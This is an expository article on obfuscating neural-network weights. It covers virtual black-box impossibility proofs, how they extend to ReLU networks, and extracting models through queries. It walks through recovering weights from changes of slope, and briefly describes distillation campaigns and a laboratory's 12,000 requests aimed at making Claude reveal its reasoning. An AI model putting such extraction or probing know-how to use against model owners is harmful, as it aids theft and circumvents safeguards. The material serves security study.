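# Cryptographic Obfuscation of Model Weights and Its Theoretical Limits

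## What it would mean to give away a model but not its weights

Cryptographic obfuscation of model weights is the attempt to turn a trained machine-learning model into a program that people can run but can't usefully reverse-engineer. The owner, who trained the model, gives the program to a recipient, who can run it without limit on a machine they control and inspect every byte of it. If the obfuscation works, inspecting the program reveals nothing the recipient couldn't have learned by choosing inputs and reading outputs. Cryptographers have studied this problem for programs in general since about 2000, and much of what anyone can prove about models follows from their work.

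### Weights, architecture and the file that holds them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its own set of factors, called weights, adds up the products and a constant, called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connection between nodes. Training consists of repeatedly adjusting them. People usually count biases among "the weights" when they talk about releasing or stealing a model. The architecture is what remains without the learned numbers. *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025) defines it as the number of layers, the size of each and the function that each hidden layer applies.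 A common choice for that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Owners guard weights because they are expensive to produce. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, attribute the expense to computation, expertise and data that others often cannot get. The simplest protection is to keep the model on a server and sell answers. Some customers cannot accept this because they would have to send their own data, such as patient records, to somebody else. *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021) reports that app developers were also leaning towards running models on phones, because phone processors had become fast enough to answer promptly. But while an owner can release a model's plain weights at any time, the release cannot be undone,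 as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

A machine has to multiply by the weights to run the network, so the weights must be on the machine. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) describes how a program using TensorFlow Lite, a widely used format for phones, computes its result from the input and the parameters stored in the model file. The architecture is on the machine too, because it specifies the order of the multiplications. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight language model as one that comes with complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Any ordinary runnable copy contains nearly all of these, whether or not the owner meant to release them.

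Encrypting the model file offers limited protection because the program must decrypt the weights before it can use them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) tested this on mobile apps that encrypted or otherwise protected their models. The researchers triggered the machine-learning functions of 29 apps and extracted models from 18 of them, using an attack they considered unsophisticated. The same survey found that 41 per cent of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all. The apps are old now, but the weakness does not depend on their age. Compiling the model into machine code does not remove it either, because tools such as *NeuroDeX* (2025) work backwards from that code to the network.

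### What an obfuscator has to do

An obfuscator is an algorithm that rewrites a program so as to hide how it works. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave the definition that the field still starts from. They state it for circuits, that is, for computations written as a fixed network of logic gates, with size counted in gates. Write C for the original circuit and O(C) for the obfuscated one. Two requirements come before any talk of secrecy:

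- Same behaviour: O(C) computes the same function as C, so the two agree on every input.
- Polynomial slowdown: there is a fixed polynomial p such that the size of O(C) is at most p(size of C).

Barak and colleagues call these the syntactic requirements, because neither hides anything. An algorithm that returns its input unchanged satisfies both.

Without the size limit, an owner could publish a complete table of the program's inputs and outputs, which would reveal nothing else about the program. For a classifier of 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images, the table would have 2^784 rows, a number with 237 digits. The limit rules out such a table but still allows impractically large programs. Cubing the size counts as polynomial growth, so a circuit of a billion gates could become one of 10^27 gates.

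The third requirement is secrecy, which Barak and colleagues define at several strengths. The strongest definition requires that anything an attacker can produce from O(C) could also be produced with query access alone. The weakest applies this guarantee only to single yes-or-no questions about the original program. Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation falls within this range because it compares the obfuscated program with query access. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) instead compares obfuscated programs with one another. How an obfuscator can be used for models depends almost entirely on which of these definitions it meets.

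### A network as a circuit

A neural network is defined mathematically over real numbers, which a circuit cannot represent in full. A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, so the network it runs can be written as a circuit. *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks* (Constantinides, 2019) describes how hardware designers do this. They round all numbers to a fixed precision, replace each arithmetic operation with gates, and use a design tool to simplify the result.

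Take a network with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, and two neurons. The first neuron computes

h = ReLU(0.73·x1 + 0.27·x2 − 0.24).

The second gives the output, which is 1 if

1.04·h + 0.22·x3 − 0.77 ≥ 0

and 0 otherwise. Now round every weight and bias to the nearest quarter and count in quarters, so that 0.73 becomes 3, 0.27 becomes 1, and so on. With H for the value of h in quarters, the first neuron computes H = ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is 1 exactly when H + x3 ≥ 3. Only whole numbers remain:

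| x1 | x2 | H | H in binary | Output if x3 = 0 | Output if x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Two wires can carry H. The left-hand bit is x1, and the right-hand bit is x1 AND x2. The output column simplifies to x1 AND (x2 OR x3), so the whole rounded network reduces to two gates.

The rounding changed the network's behaviour. On the input (1, 0, 1), the original second neuron computes about −0.04 and outputs 0, while the rounded one computes exactly 0 and outputs 1. Rounding to sixty-fourths would have preserved all eight answers but required more wires and gates. Constantinides points out that, in general, only the rounding step changes the function, and the translation into gates is exact. The program an owner would obfuscate is therefore the rounded network, and "same behaviour"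 means the behaviour of that network, rounding errors included. This difference matters little in practice. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2024) notes that networks rounded in this way have kept their performance despite considerable errors.

Translating a network of any size into gates also hides little. When Constantinides converted a small network of ReLU neurons to 4-bit arithmetic, the gates formed dense clusters, roughly one for each arithmetic operation in the original, which would show someone looking for the neurons where to start.

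Circuits can also be translated into neural networks. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) replaces each gate of a circuit with a neural subnetwork of constant size. A threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of bits reaches a set value, takes two ReLU neurons. Krishnan and Mossel (2026) observe in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* that, for whole numbers z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is negative. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates make up the complexity class TC0. So a method that obfuscated every circuit would cover neural networks, and a proof that some TC0 circuit cannot be obfuscated would also apply to some neural network.

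### Four secrets that people run together

"Protecting the model" can mean hiding its exact weights, architecture, training data or capability. Obfuscation affects each of these differently.

The exact weights are the easiest part of a model to hide and, on their own, the least worth hiding, because many sets of weights give the same function. In the network above, doubling 0.73, 0.27 and 0.24 and halving 1.04 changes no output. *MimosaNet* (2019) lists scaling among the ways a thief can alter stolen weights and keep a working network, along with added noise, further training, and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of the old one). Hiding the exact weights also doesn't necessarily hide the function. Nobody could recover 0.73 from the two-gate circuit, but anyone who reads the circuit understands the function completely.

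Opinions differ on how much the architecture matters. *MimosaNet* argues that most ownership concerns are about the model's function and learned weights, where the value lies, because most industrial applications use published architectures. *ModelObfuscator* argues that a visible architecture helps an attacker search for a surrogate, a similar model to work on in place of the original. Both arguments can hold, for different owners. Obfuscation would still leave one part of the architecture exposed, the size of the original circuit, because the definition of Barak and colleagues allows an attacker to know it.

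Training data can end up inside a model's weights. Lederer and colleagues describe an attack devised by Song and colleagues, in which someone allowed to train on private data but not to remove it hides records in the model's parameters and takes them out with the model. Hiding the weights could block this attack. It would not stop the model from outputting a training record in response to the right prompt, because the obfuscated program must give the same outputs as the original.

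Giving someone an obfuscated model necessarily gives them its capabilities. If the model can find flaws in software, they can use the obfuscated version to find the same flaws. Obfuscation might still keep them from extracting an ability that the program uses internally or that its normal behaviour does not show. In an example from Barak and colleagues, Alice has discovered a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it for some apparently weaker task, without giving him a factoring algorithm. A model trained to refuse certain requests raises a similar problem. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open weights let others modify and adapt a model. Further training may bring back what the owner trained the model to withhold. Whether obfuscation would prevent this depends on which definition of secrecy it meets.

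### Three techniques that solve other problems

Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to compute on encrypted numbers, but the result is encrypted too. A recipient with encrypted weights could run the model but would need the owner's key to read the output.

In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, so the owner has to take part every time the recipient wants an answer. In *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025) ran a two-layer network under a two-party protocol of this kind and under homomorphic encryption, with the owner acting as server in both cases. The two-party protocol took about 161 times as long as the unprotected network, and homomorphic encryption took more than 20,000 times as long.

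A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that uses hardware to hide code and data from the machine's owner, so secrecy depends on trusting the chip. In *Amulet* (2025), for example, the TEE on a user's device multiplies the weight matrices by random invertible matrices, which disguises the weights for the rest of the computation.

Obfuscation has to manage without any of this help. The recipient works alone, on ordinary hardware, and reads the outputs in the clear.

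### The vocabulary of the proofs

An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible original program, so no obfuscator that meets the size limit can be expected to withstand one. Cryptographers therefore consider efficient adversaries, which are algorithms that may make random choices and whose running time grows at most polynomially with a size parameter n, such as the length of a key.

They also tolerate a negligible probability of failure, meaning one that falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in n once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key on the first try, 1/2^n, is negligible; for 128 bits it is about 3 in 10^39. A probability of 1/n^10 is not negligible, because an adversary could repeat the attack n^10 times, which is still a polynomial number, and expect to succeed about once.

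A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given its output on a random input, an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

A pseudorandom function can be computed quickly by anyone who holds its secret key, but an efficient adversary who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot distinguish it from a function with randomly chosen values. These functions matter for obfuscation because they make the gap between having a program and being able to query it as wide as possible. The program is short, but its outputs look random to someone who has only query access.

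Cryptographers usually prove secrecy by simulation. For any efficient adversary that reads O(C) and computes something from it, the prover constructs an efficient simulator that can only query C, and shows that its results match the adversary's except with negligible probability. This means the adversary learned nothing from reading the program that it couldn't have learned from queries. For the network with three binary inputs, the simulator can simply make all eight queries and build an equivalent circuit from the resulting table. A network with 784 input pixels has too many possible inputs for this, so the proof needs a different simulator. The proof must also cover every efficient adversary, so a single one that no efficient simulator can match is enough to refute the claim.

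## The black-box ideal, its impossibility, and neural networks

A natural standard for an obfuscated model is that it should reveal no more than the same model kept on a server, where customers can only send inputs and read answers. Barak and colleagues formalized this standard in 2001 as "virtual black box" obfuscation and proved in the same paper that no obfuscator can meet it for every program.

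### The definition

Let O be an obfuscator that preserves behaviour and increases size at most polynomially. It is a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator for a family of circuits if, for every efficient adversary A, there are an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that every circuit C in the family satisfies

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

In the first probability, A reads the obfuscated program and outputs one bit. In the second, S also outputs one bit, but the superscript C means that it can only query C. Its input, 1^|C|, is a string of |C| ones, which gives S the circuit's size. Both probabilities are taken over the algorithms' random choices. If the inequality holds, reading the program rather than only querying C changes the probability of any one-bit conclusion by at most a negligible amount.

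The simulator may depend on A, but the same simulator must work for every C in the family. If the family contained only one circuit, the simulator could contain a copy of it, and an obfuscator that changed nothing would satisfy the definition. The definition is therefore only meaningful for a family in which the recipient doesn't know beforehand which member they will get. For neural networks, the family might be all networks with a given architecture, whatever their weights.

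Barak and colleagues considered four definitions of secrecy. The strongest covers anything the adversary might output. It fails because the adversary can output O(C) itself, which is a working program, and if C computes a pseudorandom function, no efficient simulator can write one from queries. A slightly weaker definition, in which the adversary's output must satisfy some chosen relation with C, fails for the same reason, since the relation could be "agrees with C on most inputs". The two remaining definitions limit the adversary to computing a function of C, or to computing one bit that answers a yes-or-no question about C, such as whether a particular weight is positive.

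Barak and colleagues chose the yes-or-no version because they wanted to prove an impossibility. An obfuscator that met any of the stronger versions would also meet this one, so proving this one impossible rules out all four. They add that this version is already too weak for many of the uses people had hoped for.

### The proof with two programs

The argument is easiest to follow when the recipient gets two obfuscated programs. Both contain the same pair of secret strings, a and b, each made of k random bits:

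C(x) = b if x = a, and k zeros otherwise.

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

The input to C is a string. The input to D is the text of a program P, which D runs on a.

If k = 4, a = 1011 and b = 0110, then C outputs 0110 on the input 1011 and 0000 on the other fifteen inputs. An adversary who holds O(C) and O(D) can run O(D) with the text of O(C) as its input, without understanding either program. O(D) behaves like D, so it runs O(C) on 1011. The result is 0110 because O(C) behaves like C, and O(D) therefore outputs 1.

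If we replace C with a program Z that outputs 0000 on every input, the adversary does the same thing but outputs 0, because Z(1011) is 0000, not 0110. The adversary's single bit therefore distinguishes C from Z unless b is all zeros, in which case the bit is 1 for both. For random b, the chance of that is 1 in 2^k.

A simulator would have to do the same using only queries. It can distinguish C from Z only by submitting a to C, or by submitting to D a program that outputs b when run on a. With four bits, it could try all sixteen inputs to C. With 128 bits, a billion queries to C would include a with a probability of about 3 in 10^30. Querying D is also unlikely to work, because the simulator has to write the submitted program itself, and that program's output on a has a 1 in 2^128 chance of equaling b. Any simulator therefore behaves almost identically in the two cases, so none can match the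 adversary, which gives opposite answers.

Unlike the simulator, the adversary has a short program that computes C. Barak and colleagues regard this as the essence of all their impossibility proofs, because one can compute on a program or feed it to other programs. No amount of scrambling prevents this, since O(C) must still run.

### One program, and then one circuit

The definition concerns a single program, so the proof combines C and D into one program F, with F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, P) = D(P). The adversary fixes the first input bit of O(F) to 0 to get a program for C and to 1 to get a program for D, then runs the second on the first. Query access to F is equivalent to query access to C and D, so the simulator can do no more than before. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length, except that D needs a time limit in case the program it is given never stops.

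Circuits raise a further difficulty because they have a fixed number of input wires. The first half of O(F) is about as large as O(F) itself, so its description doesn't fit into the input of the second half. Giving D more input wires makes F larger, and O(F) larger still.

Barak and colleagues solved this by replacing D with a circuit that lets anyone run another circuit on a, one gate at a time, without seeing a. The new D contains a secret encryption key and performs three operations:

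- Encrypt: return an encryption of any chosen bit of a.
- Combine: take two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, and return an encryption of the gate's output.
- Check: take k encrypted bits and return a if they are the bits of b.

To encrypt a bit, D picks a string r, applies a pseudorandom function to r using the secret key, and uses the resulting bit to decide whether to flip the original. The ciphertext consists of r and the possibly flipped bit. Encryptions of 0 and 1 look alike to anyone without the key. A circuit is deterministic, so a second pseudorandom function chooses r.

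A two-bit example shows how the adversary uses this. Let a = 10 and b = 11, so that C outputs 11 on 10 and 00 on everything else. Suppose the obfuscator has written C as x1 XOR (x1 AND x2), with both output wires carrying the result. (XOR gives 1 when its inputs differ.) The adversary reads these two gates off the obfuscated circuit and makes the following requests:

| Request to D | Reply | Bit inside the reply |
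|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the first bit of a | c1 | 1 |
| Encrypt the second bit of a | c2 | 0 |
| Combine c1 and c2 with AND | c3 | 0 |
| Combine c1 and c3 with XOR | c4 | 1 |
| Check (c4, c4) | 10 | (not encrypted) |

The adversary never sees the bits in the last column, but the final reply is a. The adversary then runs the first half of the program on 10, gets 11, and outputs 1 because the result is not zero. If the first half had been Z, every input would have produced 00, and the adversary would have output 0. The size of the obfuscated circuit no longer matters, because each request to combine bits involves only two ciphertexts. A circuit with a billion gates takes about a billion requests.

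The simulator can make the same kinds of requests, but it has no circuit for C, so it doesn't know which gates to ask for. If it tries a circuit of its own, it can pass the check only by guessing b. It can't learn a from the ciphertexts either, because Barak and colleagues prove that the encryption stays secure even against someone who can use the combining operation freely.

The construction needs pseudorandom functions, which exist if one-way functions do. Barak and colleagues showed that no unproven assumption is needed to rule out obfuscators that run in polynomial time, because such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. Their argument obfuscates a program that outputs a secret bit on one secret input and 0 on all others. Anyone who could reverse the obfuscation would learn the bit, which queries cannot reveal. An efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits would therefore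 imply that one-way functions exist, which would make the obfuscator impossible.

### The leak can include the whole program

The 2001 paper presented its main result in terms of a single hidden bit, but in the 2010 version the adversary recovers the complete source code. Barak and colleagues added a third part to the merged circuit, which outputs the description of D and another random string, g, when its input is a. The adversary finds a as before, then submits it to the first part to get b and to the third part to get D and g. It can then write out the original circuit exactly. An adversary with only query access cannot even distinguish g from fresh random bits.

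The attack works on any circuit with the same behaviour as the original, however the obfuscator produced it. The obfuscator therefore fails even if it has unlimited running time and needs to hide only the first bit of g from this one adversary.

Barak and colleagues also built the construction into working cryptographic tools. In their modified signature scheme, every signature includes the ordinary signature, the unobfuscatable circuit's output on the message, and the signing key masked with g. The mask hides the key from someone who sees only signatures, but someone who holds a program that produces them can reconstruct the circuit, find g and recover the key. Barak and colleagues built encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions with the same defect. All of these tools are secure by the standard definitions as long as the program stays private.

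### Allowing errors doesn't help

An owner might accept some wrong answers in exchange for secrecy. Barak and colleagues therefore considered obfuscators that may err, as long as the obfuscated program's answer on each input is correct with high probability over the obfuscator's random choices.

The attack described above could fail against such a program, because the attack's requests depend on the gates of the obfuscated circuit and an obfuscator could arrange for errors at exactly those requests. Barak and colleagues changed the construction so that the adversary uses freshly randomised ciphertexts each time. Only the two hidden bits and the choice of gate can then depend on the obfuscated circuit. The 4 pairs of bits and 16 two-input gates give 64 combinations, so an error rate of ε can rise to at most 64ε for each of these requests. The attack still succeeds when ε is small enough.

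This left open a looser kind of approximation, in which the program only has to be right on most inputs. Bitansky and Paneth settled that case in 2013 with a theorem that *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, 2015) restates. For some families of functions, the secret key stays completely hidden from queries but can be recovered from any program that agrees with the function on slightly more than half of its inputs. The proof assumes trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that shuffle a set and are easy to reverse with a secret. For these families, rounding the numbers or adding noise to the output cannot make obfuscation possible unless it corrupts nearly half of the answers.

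Canetti and colleagues then showed that a random oracle does not help. A random oracle is a perfectly random function that everyone can consult, and cryptographers use it as an idealised stand-in for a hash function. The proof starts with a program obfuscated using a random oracle, runs it on many random inputs, records the oracle's answers, and builds them into the program. The new program makes slightly more errors but no longer needs the oracle, so the theorem of Bitansky and Paneth applies to it. Idealised oracles with more algebraic structure do permit VBB obfuscation, which is one reason later constructions use such structure.

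### When the recipient has other information

The definition so far assumes that the adversary starts with only the obfuscated program. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argued that this is unrealistic. They gave both the adversary and the simulator an additional string z and required that the adversary learn nothing from the obfuscated program that the simulator could not learn from z and query access. z may be related to the particular circuit (the dependent case) or fixed before the circuit is drawn at random from the family (the independent case).

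In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. Later she gives him another for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so each is auxiliary information about the other. Releasing two obfuscated models tuned from the same weights would create a similar situation.

The results concern functions with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, a term from Goldwasser and Kalai. Such a function has sets of inputs, each of polynomial size, on which the outputs appear to contain more randomness than any short program could store. All pseudorandom functions have this property, and so do secure encryption and signature programs that draw their random choices from a pseudorandom function. For these functions, O(C) is a short program that gives the right outputs on such a set, and nobody can efficiently write such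 a program from queries to the function.

The auxiliary input turns this difference into a yes-or-no answer. Let z be a program that contains a secret bit and releases it only when given a short program with the right outputs on the chosen set. The recipient submits O(C) and gets the bit, while the simulator has nothing to submit. z must also hide the bit from anyone who reads its code, so z itself needs obfuscating. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore proved that either nobody can obfuscate programs like z, or nobody can obfuscate any function with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy when the auxiliary input may depend on the circuit. For independent auxiliary input, they proved impossibility without such a condition, but for a narrower class of programs, which reveal a function's value at x only to someone who supplies the solution to a hard puzzle about x.

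*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extends the independent case to every family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal than VBB, is possible. The auxiliary input z is an iO-obfuscated program that takes a circuit, evaluates it on the chosen inputs and applies a pseudorandom function to the results. Running z on O(C) gives a value that nobody can compute from z and queries alone. Because this result depends on iO, progress towards iO strengthens the case against VBB.

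They also showed that tolerating auxiliary input is equivalent to having a universal simulator, a single simulator that can imitate any adversary when given the adversary's code. The original definition requires a simulator to exist for each adversary but doesn't require anyone to be able to find it. If somebody learned a secret from the obfuscated program, a universal simulator would give an explicit way to learn it from queries, so the owner would know that obfuscation was not to blame. If iO exists, no VBB obfuscator can offer this assurance for functions with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

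These results cover far more ordinary programs than the original counterexample does, but the auxiliary inputs in the proofs are programs designed for the attack, which an owner is unlikely to release by accident. It is also unclear how far the results extend to trained models. A family of networks would have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy only if outputs on some inputs looked highly random even to someone who had queried the network everywhere else. Training is usually meant to produce nearly the opposite, since a classifier that generalises well gives predictable answers on inputs similar to those it has already handled.

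### From threshold circuits to neural networks

Barak and colleagues showed that VBB obfuscation fails not only for circuits in general but also for TC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits, if it is hard to factor Blum integers. These are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Restricting obfuscation to a simpler class that still includes neural networks therefore does little to avoid the impossibility result. The hardest parts of the counterexample to fit in TC0 are the encryption and the pseudorandom functions, and Naor and Reingold had already designed pseudorandom functions in TC0 under the same assumption.

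Two ReLU neurons can replace each threshold gate, because for an integer z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 0 when z is negative and 1 otherwise. The difference is a fraction only when z is strictly between −1 and 0, which can't happen if the inputs are bits and the weights are integers.

The program C from the four-bit example becomes a very small network. The condition x = 1011 holds exactly when x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3, so let z = x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 − 3. On 1011, z is 0 and the two neurons give 1 − 0 = 1. On 1111, z is −1 and they give 0. Multiplying the result by each bit of b, 0110, produces the output. The same method turns every threshold gate in the full counterexample into two neurons. The next layer's weights handle the subtraction, and the number of layers stays constant.

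A network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1. If someone submits (3, 0, 0, 0) to the small network above, z is 0 and the output is 0110, which reveals b and also that the first bit of a is 1. A network that reveals its secrets through queries cannot serve as a counterexample, but an extra first layer solves the problem. If each input x is a whole number from 0 to 255, like the brightness of a pixel, the layer can compute ReLU(x − 127) − ReLU(x − 128), which is 1 when x is at least 128 and 0 otherwise. This converts every query to bits, so queries to the network reveal no more than queries to the original circuit.

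A VBB obfuscator for all constant-depth ReLU networks with whole-number inputs would therefore also obfuscate every TC0 circuit, so no such obfuscator exists if factoring Blum integers is hard. If the number of layers can grow with network size, the networks can simulate all circuits, and no efficient VBB obfuscator exists for them, regardless of whether factoring is hard.

### What follows for trained models

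This inference shows that no VBB obfuscator works on certain neural networks, and therefore that none works on all networks. It doesn't show that any trained classifier or language model is among them. Proving this for a family of models would require finding a property that one can compute from any runnable copy of a model but not from queries to it.

A program's membership in TC0 is no evidence of whether it can be obfuscated. A program that accepts one secret password and rejects everything else is also in TC0, since it needs only one threshold gate. Goldwasser and Kalai credit Canetti and Wee with showing how to obfuscate such programs under various complexity assumptions.

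Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It contains a secret, a test that accepts any program containing the secret, and a service for computing on encrypted bits, which lets the test check programs too large to be its input. Nothing about training a network to label X-rays encourages it to develop these components. On this reading, the theorem rules out a universal obfuscator but has little bearing on the models that owners want to protect, and researchers can still look for an obfuscator that works for a useful family of models.

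But it is hard to define a class of programs that excludes the counterexample. Barak and colleagues point out that the counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so restricting circuit depth enough to exclude it would also exclude many cryptographically useful algorithms. Requiring programs to be useful would not rule out unobfuscatable ones, because their unobfuscatable signature schemes still produce good signatures.

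An owner could graft the counterexample onto an image classifier in the same way, along with a part that outputs the classifier's weights when given the secret string a. People with query access would see correct labels and learn nothing more about the weights than the labels reveal. Anyone with a runnable copy could find a by the method above and use it to extract the weights, whatever the obfuscator had done. This network would be as accurate as the original, so a theorem that "useful classifiers" can be obfuscated would have to exclude it by some criterion other than accuracy. One possible criterion is whether the weights resemble those that training tends to produce, but a proof would need a mathematical description of such weights.

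The contrived construction therefore gives no reason to think that a particular model is impossible to obfuscate. But it does make any claim of VBB security for arbitrary neural networks false, so a vendor who claims it for a specified family needs a proof that uses some special feature of that family. Barak and colleagues similarly considered the black-box paradigm "inherently flawed" as a basis for general-purpose obfuscators, but thought it worth investigating restricted classes and weaker definitions. Thirteen years after the first paper, Bitansky and colleagues wrote that the classification of programs that can and cannot be VBB-obfuscated was "still not well understood".

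### Functions that queries can learn

Barak and colleagues observe that any class of functions that can be learned exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate. The obfuscator runs the learning algorithm, answers its queries by running the original program C, and publishes the program that the algorithm produces. The published program behaves the same as C and was built only from the answers to queries, so reading it reveals nothing that queries would not. This satisfies even the strongest version of the definition.

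A linear model with three inputs, for example, computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + c, and four queries determine it completely. The input (0, 0, 0) returns c, and setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 returns c plus the corresponding weight. An owner who publishes w1, w2, w3 and c still achieves perfect VBB obfuscation, because the recipient could have computed them from those queries.

If an attack can efficiently extract an exact copy of any network in a family from queries, VBB obfuscation is possible for that family but worthless to the owner, because anyone who can query a network can copy it. The copy has to be exact because an obfuscated program must behave the same as the original, and a copy that matches on 99 per cent of inputs doesn't. Whether VBB obfuscation is possible is therefore an open question only for functions that are hard to learn exactly from queries. Being hard to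 learn doesn't determine the answer, since the password program and the counterexample are both hard to learn but only the password program can be obfuscated.

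## What input-output access alone gives away

Four queries are enough to copy a linear model with three inputs. Larger models take more queries, but no obfuscator can stop a recipient from making them. Under every definition of secrecy, the obfuscated program must give the same outputs as the original, so running it can reveal anything that querying the original would.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) studied how much someone can recover from an idealised model that answers queries and leaks nothing through timing or other side channels. They list "obfuscated models made public" as one of the situations this covers.

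### Queries that nobody can see or stop

Companies usually sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes requests from customers' software and returns answers, so they can monitor the requests. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in traffic, tools that spot accounts acting together, and stricter identity checks. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect copying.

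All of these defences need a server between the user and the model. A recipient who holds the program can run it offline for as long as they like, and the owner can neither see the queries nor cut off access.

A query limit built into the program doesn't work, because a circuit keeps no memory between runs and the recipient can reset a count stored on disk by restoring an earlier copy. The program also can't give worse answers only to people trying to copy the model, because it has no account history or traffic from other users to help identify them. The only remaining limit is the program's speed. If obfuscation makes each run take hours, copiers and honest users alike get only a few queries a day.

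Unlimited attempts help an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic could see those requests on its servers, and a server's operator can change its defences after an attack begins. A recipient who runs the model on their own machine can test it unobserved and indefinitely, against only the safeguards that the owner built in before release.

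### Reading weights from changes of slope

For some networks, queries give away the weights themselves. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2 − 6)

f = 3·h1 − 2·h2 + 4

The attacker knows this layout but none of the numbers. They hold x2 at 0, increase x1 and watch the output f. A neuron contributes nothing while its weighted sum is negative, and its contribution changes at a constant rate once the sum is positive. The output therefore follows straight lines that meet at a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds the kinks by binary search, halving any interval where the slope differs between the two ends and then checking each half. Here the kinks are at x1 = 1 and x1 = 6.

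On each straight stretch, the attacker also changes x2 slightly to measure the slope in that direction. For example, f(2, 0) = 10, f(2.1, 0) = 10.6 and f(2, 0.1) = 9.7, which gives slopes of 6 in x1 and −3 in x2.

| Stretch of the line x2 = 0 | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 between 1 and 6 | 6 | −3 |
| x1 above 6 | 4 | −9 |

The slopes change by (6, −3) at the first kink. Only one neuron switches there and the other's contribution cancels, so this change equals the switching neuron's two input weights multiplied by its output weight. The attacker doesn't know the output weight but needs only the ratio of the input weights, which is 2 to −1. The weighted sum must be zero at the kink, (1, 0), so 2·1 − 1·0 + b = 0 and the bias b is −2. At the second kink the slopes change by (−2, −6), which gives input weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and a bias of −6.

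The attacker still has to find the overall sign, because ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 2) and ReLU(−2·x1 + x2 + 2) have kinks in the same places. To test the first neuron, the attacker starts at (1, 0) and moves in the direction (3, −1), which keeps the second neuron's sum at −5. The output rises from 4 to 25 at (4, −1), but it is still 4 in the opposite direction, at (−2, 1). The first neuron is therefore active where 2·x1 − x2 − 2 is positive, so the guess was right. For the second neuron, the attacker starts at (6, 0), where the output is 34. The output is still 34 at (5, −2) but falls to 20 at (7, 2), which confirms that guess too.

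The remaining part is a linear model with h1 and h2 as its inputs. The value f(0, 0) = 4 gives the constant, and the values at (4, −1) and (7, 2) give the output weights, 3 and −2. Queries therefore reveal the weights up to order and scale. Neither affects any output, so the attacker has a perfect copy.

### Deeper networks

Other researchers had already used this method on networks with one hidden layer, and Carlini and colleagues extended it to deeper ones. Their attack recovers the first layer, computes that layer's output for any input, and then treats the remaining layers as a smaller network. Kinks from all layers appear together, so the attacker has to sort them. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same proportions between weights, while kinks from deeper neurons give proportions that look random. An error of about 10^−6 in the first layer also grows to about 10^−4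 in the second, which can ruin the third, so the attack refines each layer before moving on.

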